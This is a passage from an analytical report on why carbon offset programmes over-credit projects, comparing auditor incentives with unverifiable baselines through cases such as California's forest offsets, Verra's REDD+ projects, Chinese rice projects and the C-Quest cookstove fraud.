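The 2024 version also estimates how often the screening approved non-additional firms and rejected additional ones. About 64% of registered firms were additional, and the screening rejected 39% of the additional firms that applied. Combined with the 56% approval rate, these estimates imply that roughly 590 of every 1,000 applicants were additional and 410 were not. The screening approved about 360 of the additional firms (61%) and 200 of the non-additional ones (49%). This lowered the non-additional share from 41% of applicants to 36% of approved firms, a drop of about five percentage points.

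Stricter standards would have helped little. In the model, non-additional firms receive around 30% of credits over a wide range of thresholds, because raising the threshold drives away additional and non-additional firms in roughly equal proportions. The cost of applying and the risk of rejection also kept 44% of additional firms from applying.

These findings support the view that an independent reviewer would still approve many unearned credits, but they depend on the model, which doesn't identify why the Board's information was so poor. Some errors may have arisen because no outsider could confirm some of a firm's costs and plans, while others may have survived because a client-paid auditor didn't question them. Both would appear in the model as noise. A better auditor could have reduced the second kind of error, but probably couldn't have learned what the firm privately knew about its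 own growth.

### California's forest regulator

California avoided much of the argument over individual baselines by setting common rules. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) adopts the rules for the state's offset programme and issues the credits. For a forest project, an outside verifier checks the carbon measurements, and CARB checks that the project has followed the rules. Companies covered by the state's emissions cap can use the credits to meet part of their obligations, so each unearned credit allows an extra tonne of pollution.

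Most of the forest credits go to landowners at the start of a project. The owner measures the carbon on the land and submits a scenario of how logging would change it over the next 100 years without credits. The scenario's 100-year average is the baseline, and the owner receives credits for the difference between it and today's carbon. CARB doesn't let the baseline fall below the regional average for similar forests, which it calls common practice. Owners therefore earn the most credits by claiming that logging would bring the average down to common practice. *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) found that 89% of the projects it analysed had baselines within 5% of common practice.

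The regional average therefore largely determines how many credits an owner gets, and CARB's averages often combined very different kinds of forest. Suppose a region is half dry woodland, which stores 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and half wet forest, which stores 200. The average is 150, so the owner of an ordinary wet forest can claim 50 credits per hectare straight away without changing anything. The owner of dry woodland gets no upfront credits and has little reason to join. Although the average is accurate for the region, it is much too low for the landowners who apply.

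Badgley and colleagues recalculated the averages, comparing each project with inventory plots of the same forest type in the same region. Across 65 projects with 102 million upfront credits, they estimated that 30 million credits, or 29%, were unearned (uncertainty range 20% to 38%). At market prices, the excess credits were worth about $410 million.

Neither auditor incentives nor unverifiable baselines explain this error. Verifiers had to accept CARB's average, and Badgley and colleagues found the mistake without observing a counterfactual. They used project records and US Forest Service data, which CARB's averages also relied on. The error came from the rule, and landowners' freedom to choose whether to join made it larger.

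CARB took the averages from the Climate Action Reserve, a non-profit registry that had developed them for the voluntary market. CARB later updated the numbers with the Forest Service but kept the method. So although landowners could not switch to a more lenient regulator, the state's rule came from a market where registries compete for developers. The programme also used upfront credits to help with a project's initial cost and to reward owners for protecting forests that already hold unusually large amounts of carbon. That may be worthwhile, but it directs money to these forests whether or not anyone was going to log them.

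The 29% doesn't include owners who would never have logged down to any average. To look for such owners, Coffield, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits*, used satellite-based maps of carbon and logging to compare all 37 of the programme's improved forest management projects within California with similar land nearby. Most forests in the north-west of the state had been gaining carbon since at least the mid-1980s, whether or not they were enrolled. Enrolled land did not gain carbon faster after it joined, and logging did not decline on most of it.

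Land owned by large timber companies had been heavily logged before the projects began, so the companies may have earned credits for forest that was already growing back. In the 90 projects described earlier, by contrast, owners had logged less than average for decades.

The carbon maps stop in 2017, only about five years after the earliest projects began, and a change in management could take longer to show. The two studies also share three researchers, so the second isn't a fully independent check on the first. But if Coffield and colleagues are right, the true share of unearned credits is well above 29%, because Badgley and colleagues didn't challenge the owners' claims that they would have logged their forests down to the average.

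## Do client-paid auditors do better on things that can be measured?

If auditors fail mainly because nobody can observe a baseline, they should do better on things they can measure, such as trees, fuel and cookstoves, even when the developer pays them. If the main problem is the fee, they should be lenient about those too. Client-paid auditors in Gujarat misreported even pollution that a second team could measure, which supports the second explanation. The evidence from carbon projects is more mixed.

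### Seventy forest projects

Foster, Wang and colleagues' *Assessing audit impact and thoroughness of VCS forest carbon offset projects* tests whether audits reduce the number of credits. It compares the credits forecast in the project document with the credits approved for the same period, for all 70 forest projects that had passed both validation and a first verification under version 3 of Verra's rules by July 2017. Developers under these rules hire their own auditors, so the payment arrangement stays the same while what the auditor can check varies.

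Planned deforestation is clearing that someone has legal permission to carry out, so its baseline relies on documents. Unplanned deforestation is clearing by small farmers and others without permission, and its baseline comes from models and reference areas.

| Project type | Projects | Forecast credits per year | Approved credits per year | Change | Median audit hours per 1,000 hectares | Median corrections demanded |
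|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree planting | 19 | 1.17 million | 0.34 million | −71% | 40 | 32 |
| Improved forest management | 11 | 0.83 million | 0.65 million | −21% | 60 | 17 |
| Avoided planned deforestation | 9 | 3.79 million | 3.65 million | −3% | 120 | 54 |
| Avoided unplanned deforestation | 31 | 17.0 million | 17.8 million | +5% | 4 | 35 |

The first two changes were statistically significant and the other two were not. The figures for hours cover only 33 projects because they came from three auditing firms that agreed to share them. Tree planting and improved forest management supplied 5% of the approved credits, so in most of the market the audits made no detectable difference to the total.

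Foster and colleagues think the explanation is what auditors can check cheaply. On a field visit, an auditor can re-measure the trees in a few sample plots, and the verification reports for the first two types concentrated on the carbon in the trees and soil. In projects against unplanned deforestation, developers commonly revised the baseline using satellite images of the reference area. Collecting and analysing such images is expensive, so auditors may be unable to scrutinise the result. In any case, auditors criticise the developer's monitoring report until they are satisfied, rather than calculating the credits independently.

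If this reading is right, it supports the baseline explanation, because auditors on the same kind of contract made a difference where they had something to measure. But the comparison reflects much more than the auditors' work.

### How much of the fall came from auditors?

Suppose a developer forecasts credits for 1,000 hectares of new trees and plants only 600. The approved credits will be 40% below the forecast even if the auditor corrects nothing, because the developer's own monitoring report already claims less. Drought or slow early growth has the same effect. A better test of the auditor's effect would compare the first draft of the monitoring report with the version the auditor accepted.

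Foster and colleagues traced three of the reductions to audit findings:

- At Alto Huayabamba in Peru, where approved credits were 78% below the forecast, the findings reduced the planted area, removed trees shorter than 1.3 metres and replaced a formula meant for a wetter climate.
- At El Arriero in Uruguay, down 92%, the findings led to a more cautious calculation of soil carbon under an updated methodology.
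- At a reforestation project in Ghana, down 76%, the findings corrected errors in re-measured plots and capped the credits at a long-term average.

These three projects account for about 14% of the total fall in tree-planting credits. Forteko, also in Uruguay, and TIST, a group of small tree-planting schemes in Kenya, account for another 60%. Their credits fell by 87% and 85% respectively, and Foster and colleagues don't explain either drop. Forteko had the same technical developer, auditor and audit dates as El Arriero, so the same soil correction may have applied there. In that case, audit findings could explain up to about half of the total fall.

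Re-measuring trees only partly explains even the traced reductions. The soil correction at El Arriero, by far the largest of the three, came from a newer rulebook, which an auditor can apply at a desk. Only the Ghana findings involved errors in re-measured plots, and that project accounts for less than half a percent of the fall. Foster and colleagues also cite research that attributes 65–70% of the error in forest carbon estimates to modelling, mainly the choice of formula, which re-measuring trees can't correct.

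The fall is not due to just a few large projects. Of the 19 tree-planting projects, 17 ended up below their forecast, and the total still drops by 57% without Forteko and TIST Kenya. Developers' forecasts for tree planting were consistently too high, but it is much less clear how often an auditor lowered them.

The improved forest management result is more fragile because three of the 11 projects, in China, the Republic of Congo and Papua New Guinea, account for 85% of the shortfall from the forecast. Nine projects received fewer credits than forecast and two received the same number.

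The small change for planned deforestation is also misleading, because two large Brazilian projects supplied 84% of the approved credits and received almost exactly what their developers had forecast. Credits for the other seven projects, all smaller, fell by 19%, close to the 21% for improved forest management. With only nine projects, the contrast between planned deforestation and improved forest management depends on the two in Brazil. Auditors spent the most time per hectare on planned deforestation projects and demanded the most corrections, probably because they were examining the legal documents behind the baseline. The fall in credits for the seven smaller projects is weak evidence that auditors can influence a baseline when it is based on documents.

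Of the 31 projects to prevent unplanned deforestation, 19 received more credits than forecast. Two in Madagascar received 4.6 and 2.9 times the forecast. Their verification reports gave two reasons: the projects had protected the forest better than expected, and the reference areas had lost forest faster than expected. Satellite images can confirm both. But faster loss in the reference areas raises the baseline, and that justifies more credits only if the project's own forest would have come under the same growing pressure, which the images can't confirm.

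The sample also leaves out some of what auditors do. Foster and colleagues excluded 47 other projects that were under the same version of the rules but had not passed a first verification. Some were probably too recent, but if an auditor had stopped any of the others, its strictest decision would not appear in the results. If the published project documents are the versions that passed validation, the forecasts already include any corrections the auditor made at that stage, including changes to the baseline.

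Auditors generally spent more hours on projects with larger forecasts and demanded more corrections from them, except for planned deforestation projects. This counts slightly against the idea that auditors go easy on their biggest clients, though larger projects also pay larger fees, which cover more hours.

A project can receive fewer credits than its developer forecast and still be over-credited. Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, received 20% fewer than forecast, yet it is among the 95 over-credited projects that Giles and Coglianese selected. Verra complained about that selection, but 21 of its 33 approved auditors had helped to audit those projects. Foster and colleagues advised buyers who wanted credits for real tonnes of carbon to choose tree planting and improved forest management, because audits seemed to remove the excess credits there. California's forest projects give reason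 to doubt that advice, because verifiers checked the trees but had to accept the state's inflated baselines.

The 70 projects are therefore weak evidence that auditors do better on things they can measure. The sample can't show that client payment is harmless, because clients paid every auditor in it.

### Power plants in Europe

In principle, the EU Emissions Trading System separates the two explanations more cleanly. Power plants and factories must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Their operators hire and pay the accredited verifiers who check their annual emissions reports, which creates much the same conflict of interest as a carbon offset auditor has. But the verifiers don't have to consider what a plant would have emitted in other circumstances, because the number of allowances owed depends only on actual emissions. Most operators calculate their emissions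 from the fuel they burn, and some measure the gas in the chimney.

Suppose a power plant burns 1,000 terajoules of natural gas in a year. Each terajoule releases about 56 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the operator owes about 56,000 allowances. To hide a tenth of that, the operator would have to explain away 100 terajoules of gas that its supplier has metered and billed. A lenient verifier might not ask for the invoices, but a regulator can ask for them later. There is no equivalent record of the trees a forest would have lost without an offset project.

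A long run of clean reports wouldn't prove that the verifiers are accurate, and operators can tamper with physical evidence too, as with the falsified coal samples in China. Metering makes leniency easier to catch, but only if someone other than the verifier checks.

### Rice fields in China

Carbon auditors have also approved claims that were wrong about checkable facts. In 2024 Verra rejected 37 projects in China that claimed to cut methane by changing how farmers managed water in rice fields. A whistleblower had raised concerns, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra suspends four VVBs involved in rice carbon over-crediting scandal* (2025). Verra found problems with the designation of projects as small-scale, overstated project areas, and too little evidence for additionality, the baseline, or the new farming practices. Remote-sensing data supported these concerns. Of the 37 projects, 25 had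 received more credits than they had earned.

The area of a rice field can be measured, unlike additionality and the baseline, which involve a counterfactual. An auditor can compare the developer's map with a satellite image, much as Verra's reviewers did. So the developers made false claims, and the auditors accepted some they could have tested. Verra, which usually defends its auditors, conceded that there were "real concerns around the performance of certain VVBs", its term for auditing firms.

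An auditor that approves an inflated area may be lenient to keep a client, but it may also lack the skill to read the images or have quoted a fee too low to cover the work. Verra's findings don't distinguish between these explanations. Leniency and low fees are both connected to how developers hire auditors, since a developer who wants an easy audit can choose a cheap one.

The consequences so far have come from the registry, Verra, which in March 2025 suspended the four auditing firms involved: China Classification Society Certification Company, China Quality Certification Center, CTI Certification and TÜV Nord Cert. The suspensions covered agriculture, forestry and other land-use projects, though for TÜV Nord they applied only to projects in China (Verra, *Suspension of VVBs Involved in Rice Cultivation Projects in China*, 2025). These are sanctions under a private programme's rules, not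 court findings. Verra also sought compensation from the developers for the excess credits, but VAN's *Carbon credit auditors suspended for failures in sham rice-farming offsets* (2025) reported that month that nobody had yet compensated for them.

Deception is a stronger possibility in a related case. Verra rejected four land-use projects by a fertiliser company in Guizhou province because their auditors could not confirm that the authorities had authorised the projects or that the company's documents were authentic. It also began reviews of 45 other projects. These actions don't prove that any documents were forged. A government permit is among the easiest kinds of evidence to check, because the office concerned either issued it or didn't, but an auditor still needs that office to answer.

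### C-Quest's cookstoves

The case of C-Quest Capital is much clearer. The Washington, D.C., company was one of the world's largest developers of carbon projects and earned credits by distributing efficient cookstoves and LED light bulbs. The number of credits depended on data about how many stoves and bulbs were in use and how much energy they saved.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, described what happened in its order *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024), which uses the company's legal name. The company admitted that it had intentionally given false information about its stoves to both the registry and the auditors, and had received millions more credits than it was entitled to. Its staff called falsifying the data "managing" it.

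The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced criminal charges against two of the company's executives in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*. In August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia reportedly showed about half the emission cuts the company had expected. According to the indictment, the executives agreed to change the results and had someone outside the company fill in survey forms to match. The indictment also alleges that employees rebuilt or repaired missing or broken stoves in a survey sample, then reported them as working.

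Repairs of that kind would defeat a simple backcheck. Suppose a project has 100,000 stoves, of which 60% work, and the developer surveys 100 of them. If employees repair the 40 broken ones, an auditor who visits the same 100 households will find every stove working. The developer can then claim credits for 100,000 stoves instead of 60,000. To catch this, the auditor would have to choose different households and arrive unannounced.

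On the admitted facts, C-Quest deceived its auditors. The auditors may also have been lenient, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has little reason to insist on a fresh sample at the client's expense. But an auditor with no tie to C-Quest would also have approved the credits if it had relied on the company's surveys. Changing who pays the auditor also wouldn't have affected the company's other kinds of influence. C-Quest helped create the methodology for its cookstove projects, according to the CFTC's order, and *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024), a civil complaint against its founder and former chief executive, alleges that he sat on the registry's board during the fraud.

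The legal outcomes differ for the company and the individuals, and the criminal charges date from October 2024:

- Prosecutors charged Kenneth Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who headed the carbon accounting team, with wire fraud, commodities fraud and conspiracy. Newcombe also faced securities fraud charges. He reportedly denied the charges, according to Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025). The charges are allegations, not findings of guilt.
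- Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy and agreed to cooperate.
- Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had reported the misconduct itself and agreed to cancel or void as many credits as it had wrongly obtained. It agreed to pay the CFTC $1 million, according to Global Relay's *Agencies bring civil, criminal charges for firm's massive carbon credit frauds*. A separate settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission carried no penalty.

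Verra cancelled five million of the company's credits, as Keating reported in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*.

Sometimes auditors can't reach the stoves. The Straits Times' *UN-approved carbon credit project in Myanmar under fire* (2026) reports that critics of a cookstove project object to remote audits and weak checks in a conflict zone, and think the project may be "systematically over credited". The UN is due to review their concerns in February 2027. An auditor can easily count stoves in a village it can enter, but from abroad it depends on other people's accounts, much as it depends on the developer's documents for a baseline.

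### German credits for Chinese oil sites

In the German case, investigators suspected the auditors themselves. Germany let fuel suppliers meet part of their legal climate obligations with credits from projects that cut emissions at oil production sites, for example by capturing gas operators would otherwise have burned. Many of the projects were in China. In 2024 the German Environment Agency began to suspect that some were ineligible or fraudulent, and the government closed the scheme to new projects.

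A visit can usually establish whether an oil site has new gas-capture equipment, and dated satellite images can help show whether the equipment was there before the project began. Berlin prosecutors opened a fraud investigation that year, with managers and employees of auditing firms among the suspects. If the suspicion is correct, the auditors helped to deceive the agency, and were neither unconsciously biased nor deceived themselves.

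Client payment makes that kind of collusion easier to arrange, because a developer can look for a willing firm. The agency was also far from the sites and relied heavily on the auditors' reports. Even an auditor appointed by the agency could have taken a bribe, but a second team visiting the same site would have had a good chance of finding that the equipment was missing or old.

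## Can a baseline be checked after the fact?

Researchers can estimate a forest project's baseline afterward from what happened over the same years in similar forests that had no project. This is less direct than returning to an oil site to look for the equipment, because nobody can observe clearing that was prevented. But if the comparison is good enough, a baseline is much easier to verify when someone estimates it later than when a developer forecasts it.

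Almost all the forest credits sold so far have used forecast baselines. A forecast can be wrong even when nobody cheats. In Brazil, the government cut deforestation sharply between 2004 and 2012, so developers who had projected the earlier losses forward took credit for preventing clearing that public policy had stopped. An ex post baseline avoids this error because researchers estimate it afterwards from places with the same policies and crop prices. West, Bomfim and Haya, who found the 14-fold range in permitted baselines, regard such methods as best practice.

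Researchers who use an ex post baseline must still assume that the project's forest and the comparison forests would have changed in the same way without the project. But this assumption is narrower than a ten-year forecast, and they can partly test it on data from the years before the project began.

### A blend of other forests

The simplest check is to choose comparison areas whose history resembles the project's, measure their later forest loss by satellite, and subtract the project's own loss. A single area rarely matches well, so many researchers use synthetic control, which finds the weighted average of areas that best reproduces the project's history.

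Suppose the hypothetical forest has three possible comparison areas, each also covering 100,000 hectares. The figures are hectares of forest lost in a year:

| Area | Two years before | One year before | First project year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 240 | 250 | 60% |
| B | 500 | 540 | 625 | 40% |
| C | 900 | 400 | 300 | 0% |
| Blend | 320 | 360 | 400 | |
| Project forest | 320 | 360 | 200 | |

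A weighted average of 60% A and 40% B matches the project's losses in both earlier years, although neither resembles the project on its own. C gets no weight because its losses were falling while the project's were rising. In the first project year, the weighted average lost 400 hectares and the project lost 200. The estimated saving is therefore 200 hectares, or 60,000 tonnes at 300 tonnes a hectare, while the developer claimed 800 hectares. Real studies match on about a decade of losses and on features such as slope and rainfall, and the fit is never this close.

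To find the error band, researchers run placebo tests. They pretend that each comparison area had a project, build a blend for it from the others, and record the gap. None of these areas had a project, so any gap is noise. If 95% of the placebo gaps fall within 150 hectares of zero, the saving is 200 hectares give or take 150, or between 15,000 and 105,000 tonnes. The project probably had some effect, but the developer's figure of 240,000 tonnes is far outside the band.

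With noisier placebos, say 250 hectares either way, the saving could be anywhere from zero to 450 hectares. The researchers could no longer show that the project had worked, but they could still reject the claim of 800 hectares.

### Twenty-six sites in six countries

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues applied synthetic control to 27 Verra-certified REDD+ projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, Tanzania, Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles of the same size at random across the country. They kept the circles whose surroundings had been losing forest at about the same rate as the project's surroundings, and blended those into a synthetic control.

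The researchers dropped five sites with poor matches, and six of the remaining 26 showed a significant reduction in deforestation. Developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020 from the 18 projects that published enough data. The researchers estimated that 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, would have represented real cuts. They attributed most of the shortfall to exaggerated baselines and less of it to poor conservation work. They could not determine with their method why the baselines were exaggerated, but they listed bad foresight, rules that fixed a baseline for ten years, and deliberate inflation as possible reasons.

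*Science* published a revised version later that year. In reply, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for *Science* to retract the paper or revise it heavily. Five of the reply's eleven authors worked for Space Intelligence, which sells data for forest carbon projects, and another was an unpaid member of a Verra advisory group. They declared these ties, and their objections are specific enough to judge on their merits.

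The first concerns the satellite data, a global map of forest loss whose makers warn against using it to measure areas directly. If satellites detect a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly flag a share *f* of standing forest, then:

measured saving = true saving × (*d* − *f*)

The map's makers put *d* at 83% and *f* at 0.2% in wet tropical forest, so a true saving of 200 hectares would show up as about 166. In the drier woodlands of southern Africa, one field study put *d* at 19% and *f* at 8%, so the same saving would show up as 22 hectares, and an effective project could easily look ineffective.

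The second objection concerns the comparison areas. One Congolese project sits in dense rainforest, but three of the four areas in its blend were savanna and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project lay entirely inside a logging concession that it was meant to keep inactive, while none of its comparison areas were in a logging concession. The matching also left out distance to roads, which one review found to be the best predictor of deforestation. The developer's own distant reference region was hardly better, since it was apparently closer to major markets.

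Mitchard and colleagues also thought the original check on the blends was too lax. West, Wunder and colleagues had built each blend from the first half of the pre-project years and tested it on the second half, passing it if the final gap was under 0.5% of the project's area. For a forest that has lost only 0.3% of its trees, that allows an error larger than the entire loss. Under two stricter tests, 24 of 30 sites failed. One of the cut-offs was partly subjective, because the critics chose it to keep the projects where the match looked good by eye, but the original standard still looks too generous for forests with little clearing.

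They then reran the analysis without the filter on surrounding forest loss, and the result reversed at seven sites. Five changed from apparent failures to apparent successes, and two changed the other way. In the critics' own table, the filter made projects look better at 18 of the 30 sites, so the reversals are a sign that the results are unstable, not that the filter is biased against projects.

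### How far the estimate moves

Mitchard and colleagues corrected two calculations by West, Wunder and colleagues, though they did not produce a complete estimate of their own. First, the West study had compared real savings with the credits developers forecast, not the smaller number the developers received. Verra raised a similar complaint about journalists' use of another study. Second, the West study had used baseline figures that included clearing from before the projects started, which made each hectare saved appear to hold less carbon than it did.

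The first three rows below come from the rebuttal's figures. The last two apply its satellite error rates in a way chosen to favor the projects.

| Estimate | Share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| As published in *Science* | 6.1% |
| Compared with credits issued, not forecast | 8.3% |
| With the carbon per hectare also corrected | 9.8% |
| Allowing for clearing that satellites miss in wet forest | 11.8% |
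| Also treating every credit from the African projects as real | 15.7% |

The satellite problem is worst for the African projects, but they had received under 4% of the credits, so they make little difference to the total.

None of this fixes the poor matches, but the rebuttal's tables allow a rough test of how much they matter. Five of the six sites that pass both of the stricter tests also have credit figures, and together they received 59% of the credits in the sample. With the corrected carbon figures, about 6% of their credits were real. This includes all the credits from two small projects, one in Peru and one in Colombia, and none from the two largest. As a group, the well-matched projects look no better than the badly matched ones, though five is a very small sample.

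Mitchard and colleagues only touch on the best argument for the projects. West, Wunder and colleagues counted a project's savings as zero whenever they were not statistically significant. In the critics' rerun with the filter, 23 of the 30 sites lost less forest than their blends, though often by amounts too small or noisy to be significant. Treating all of these insignificant differences as zero must discard some real savings.

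The largest project in the sample, in Colombia, had received 22.3 million credits, a third of the total, though the original analysis found no saving. The rerun put its saving at about 7,000 hectares with the filter, but without the filter the project lost 2,500 hectares more than its blend. The higher estimate equals only about 2.3 million tonnes, a tenth of the credits issued. The method can't establish whether this project saved anything, but both results are far below the developer's figure.

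The regional averages support much the same conclusion, except in Africa. In the preprint, changing how the comparison areas were selected raised the estimated saving in Peru from 686 to 1,269 hectares a year for the average project, against a baseline that predicted 3,661 hectares of clearing. The African estimates vary much more with the method. Mitchard and colleagues point out that they range from 0% to 50% of the baseline, before any allowance for what the satellites missed. The study therefore can't support a firm figure for the African projects.

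Elsewhere, the two camps are much closer to each other than either is to the developers. Verra, citing Space Intelligence's chief scientist, says the finding that only 10% of credits were real "has been discredited". But that company's researchers put the corrected figure at 9.8%. They would answer, fairly, that correcting the arithmetic doesn't mean endorsing the method, and that the true figure could be higher. They also concede that some projects may have received too many credits.

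*The REDD controversy*, by the carbon credit rating firm Calyx Global, defends synthetic control on the ground that a comparison area doesn't have to resemble the project area if its forest loss has followed the same path. This standard is too loose, because two forests can have identical histories until a logging company starts work in one of them, and the Congolese project existed to prevent such logging.

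Mitchard and colleagues recommend instead matching thousands of small squares of forest one by one. One study they cite had already used this technique on REDD+ projects and found that forest loss averaged 0.2% a year inside them and 0.4% in matched forest outside. The projects had roughly halved deforestation, which is a real achievement, but so had the project in the hypothetical forest, where three-quarters of the credits were unearned. West, Wunder and colleagues note that these savings, too, are well below what developers claimed.

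In the largest pooled re-estimate, Swinfield and colleagues found a 10.7-fold gap across 44 projects, which is further evidence against the developers' baselines. Many of the evaluations behind it use similar satellite data and could share some errors, but they would all have to be wrong by a very large factor for the developers' baselines to be correct.

### Drawing lots

Random assignment would end most of the argument about comparison areas. In the earlier example of 200 forests, a lottery protected 100 of them, which then emitted 60,000 tonnes less on average than the rest. Suppose emissions vary from forest to forest with a standard deviation of 50,000 tonnes. The standard error of the difference is then:

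√(50,000²/100 + 50,000²/100) ≈ 7,100 tonnes

The average saving is 60,000 tonnes, give or take about 14,000. Comparing just one protected forest with one unprotected forest would give an error of about 139,000 tonnes either way, which is too large for the comparison to be useful.

Such trials are feasible for forests. Jayachandran and co-authors (2017) ran one in Uganda, where they offered forest owners in randomly chosen villages money to conserve their trees. The design also deals with adverse selection, where some owners who accept the money would never have cut their trees. The villages without payments contain similar owners, so if researchers compare whole villages, including the owners who turned the money down, paying people who change nothing makes the programme look less effective. In an ordinary offset project, such owners generate credits.

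A developer would find a randomised trial hard to copy. It would have to identify twice as much land as it meant to protect, leave half of it unprotected, and sell credits for the average effect. A trial also measures one scheme at one level of payment, so it can't supply a baseline for a forest in Peru. Randomised trials are better suited to showing which kinds of project work and to testing whether synthetic control can reproduce their results.

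### What Verra has adopted

VM0048, the methodology with which Verra stopped developers from setting their own baselines, still relies on forecasts, though it is sometimes described as the answer to this research. According to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026), the historical average covers ten years, and all the projects in a state or country share one total, so one project's share can grow only if another's shrinks. The baseline lasts six years instead of ten.

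Where deforestation is falling, as in parts of the Amazon, a ten-year average will still predict too much of it. The maps also take little account of how land is used, so a well-guarded state reserve at the edge of a farming frontier can look as threatened as its neighbours. Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and monitor forest loss in their own projects.

No project had received credits under VM0048 by mid-April 2026, two and a half years after its release, though several had applied. Verra's *July 2026 Newsletter* (2026) announced none either. The only evidence on its effect is therefore projections. Calyx Global looked at 15 established projects in Brazil and expected them to receive about 40% fewer credits on average than under their old baselines. Almost half could lose 50% or more of their credits, some could lose 90%, and a few could gain slightly.

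The 40% cut is large but may not be enough. If those projects had been over-credited as heavily as the 44 that Swinfield and colleagues studied, they would still receive more than six credits for each real tonne. Calyx Global is more hopeful because the new maps agree closely with its own model, and it sees a path to a BBB rating, higher than it has been able to give this type of project before. But its model and Verra's share many variables, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that either is right.

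The 97 existing projects must switch to the new baseline at their first verification after the map for their area has been out for six months, so developers can delay the switch by seeking verification earlier. Several asked for it just before the deadline. Only three of the five projects seeking verification in Peru will use the new map, and probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia will. Some may have been unable to wait, but the projects with the most to lose from a new baseline have the strongest incentive to verify early.

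Verra's methodology for managed forests, VM0045, compares sample plots inside a project with matched plots from a national forest inventory, and updates the comparison as foresters remeasure both. In December 2025, Verra announced 18,326 credits under the latest version for a project in the central Appalachians (Verra, 2025). Matched plots should remove much of the error that California's regional averages introduced. But they can't show whether the owners who enrol were less likely to log than the owners of the matched plots, so adverse selection remains.

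Tree planting is an easier case because unplanted pasture usually changes slowly, and any natural regrowth is visible on neighbouring land. ESG Post's *Mombak and Isometric set a new standard for forest carbon credits* reports that the registry Isometric certified 21,771 credits for restoring pasture in the Brazilian Amazon, using baselines that change with observed conditions. These schemes show that registries can issue credits ex post, but independent evaluations are still needed to establish whether the credits are accurate.

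### What comparison can't reach

Better statistics reduce only some of the uncertainty, which is greatest for single projects. Placebo tests give an uncertainty band for each project, but the band relies on the assumption that the project differs from its comparison areas only in ways the researchers have measured. A road that a minister has privately promised, or a landowner who would never have sold to loggers, will not appear in the data. REDD-Monitor quotes Rana, Fleischman and Sharma's view that these problems are likely to be more severe across whole jurisdictions, the scale at which VM0048 sets its baselines.

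Leakage can distort the comparison. Suppose loggers shut out of the hypothetical forest clear an extra 50 hectares in the forest that serves as its comparison. The comparison forest now loses 450 hectares instead of 400, so the project appears to have saved 250 hectares when the true net saving is 150. Researchers can avoid this by choosing distant areas, but these match less well, which was the problem in Congo. If the displaced logging moves abroad through the timber market, no choice of comparison area will reveal it.

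Some projects have no comparison group. A national programme covers every forest in the country, and a project against one particular logging concession needs another concession in the same position for comparison. West, Wunder and colleagues warn that long projects can also lose their comparison areas, which may be cleared or enrolled in projects of their own. They add that someone could deliberately degrade a comparison area to make a project look good.

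A fixed statistical method still improves auditing because it leaves less to the auditor's judgement. Under the old rules, an auditor had to decide whether a reference area was similar enough or an assumption cautious enough, and could favour the client each time. If the registry specifies the satellite map, the pool of comparison areas, the matching variables and the computer code, the auditor only has to confirm the project's boundary and run the program. The resulting number may be wrong, but it will not depend on who pays the auditor. A second auditor who runs the program should get the same number, so a registry could backcheck the result and penalise a discrepancy.

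The discretion moves to whoever writes the method for estimating the baseline. In the Colombian project, keeping or dropping one filter decides whether the estimate supports 2.3 million credits or none. A developer who could choose after seeing both results would choose the 2.3 million, and an auditor could find that choice defensible. People whose income doesn't grow with the number of credits therefore have to settle the method before anyone knows which projects it will favour. Verra, the registry, doesn't quite meet the income condition because it charges a levy on each tonne claimed.

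## Which reforms address which cause?

When a registry fixes the method in advance, it reduces the error in the estimate and also leaves a biased auditor less to decide. The two explanations of over-crediting are therefore hard to separate, because each cause makes the other worse. SOMO's *The offset industry, riddled with conflicts of interest, is not fixable*, from a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, imagines a project that could earn 100 credits or 1,000, depending on how rigorous its accounting is. Suppose the project emits nothing itself, so its credits equal its baseline. Defensible baselines run from 100 to 1,000 tonnes, and the true figure, which nobody knows, is 200. The auditor approves:

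baseline = lowest + b × (highest − lowest)

Here b is how far up the range the auditor lets the developer go. An auditor who favours the client might allow a b of 0.9, while a neutral one would settle on 0.5. Better estimation might narrow the range to 150–300.

| | Range of 100 to 1,000 | Range of 150 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor who favours the client | 910 | 285 |
| Neutral auditor | 550 | 225 |

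Replacing the auditor removes 360 unearned credits under the loose rules and 60 under the tight ones. Tightening the rules removes 625 if the auditor is biased and 325 if not. The share of the excess attributed to the auditor therefore depends on which problem the registry fixes first.

Better estimation helps more in this example partly because the new range is close to the truth. California's regional averages left landowners and verifiers little choice over the baseline, but the resulting baselines were inaccurate. A narrow range also has to be enforced, and SOMO argues that new methodologies distract from the conflicts of interest in how auditors verify projects.

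South Pole, the developer of the Kariba forest project in Zimbabwe, first expected about 52 million credits, according to Ostfeld, but one of Verra's approved methodologies raised the estimate to nearly 200 million. An auditor who checked only whether South Pole had followed the methodology would have had little reason to insist on the lower number.

### Changing the auditor's incentives

Verra began scoring its auditors in 2024. According to Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program*, each auditor receives a private scorecard at least once a year, based mainly on Verra's reviews of the auditor's reports, audits that Verra's staff observe, and any sanctions. Verra also publishes a summary that shows, for each methodology, how many requests an auditor submitted, what share Verra approved, and how many rounds of questions those requests needed. In its broader tables, Verra leaves out auditors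 who fall below its benchmark and those with no recent reviews, so it is hard to tell why an auditor is missing.

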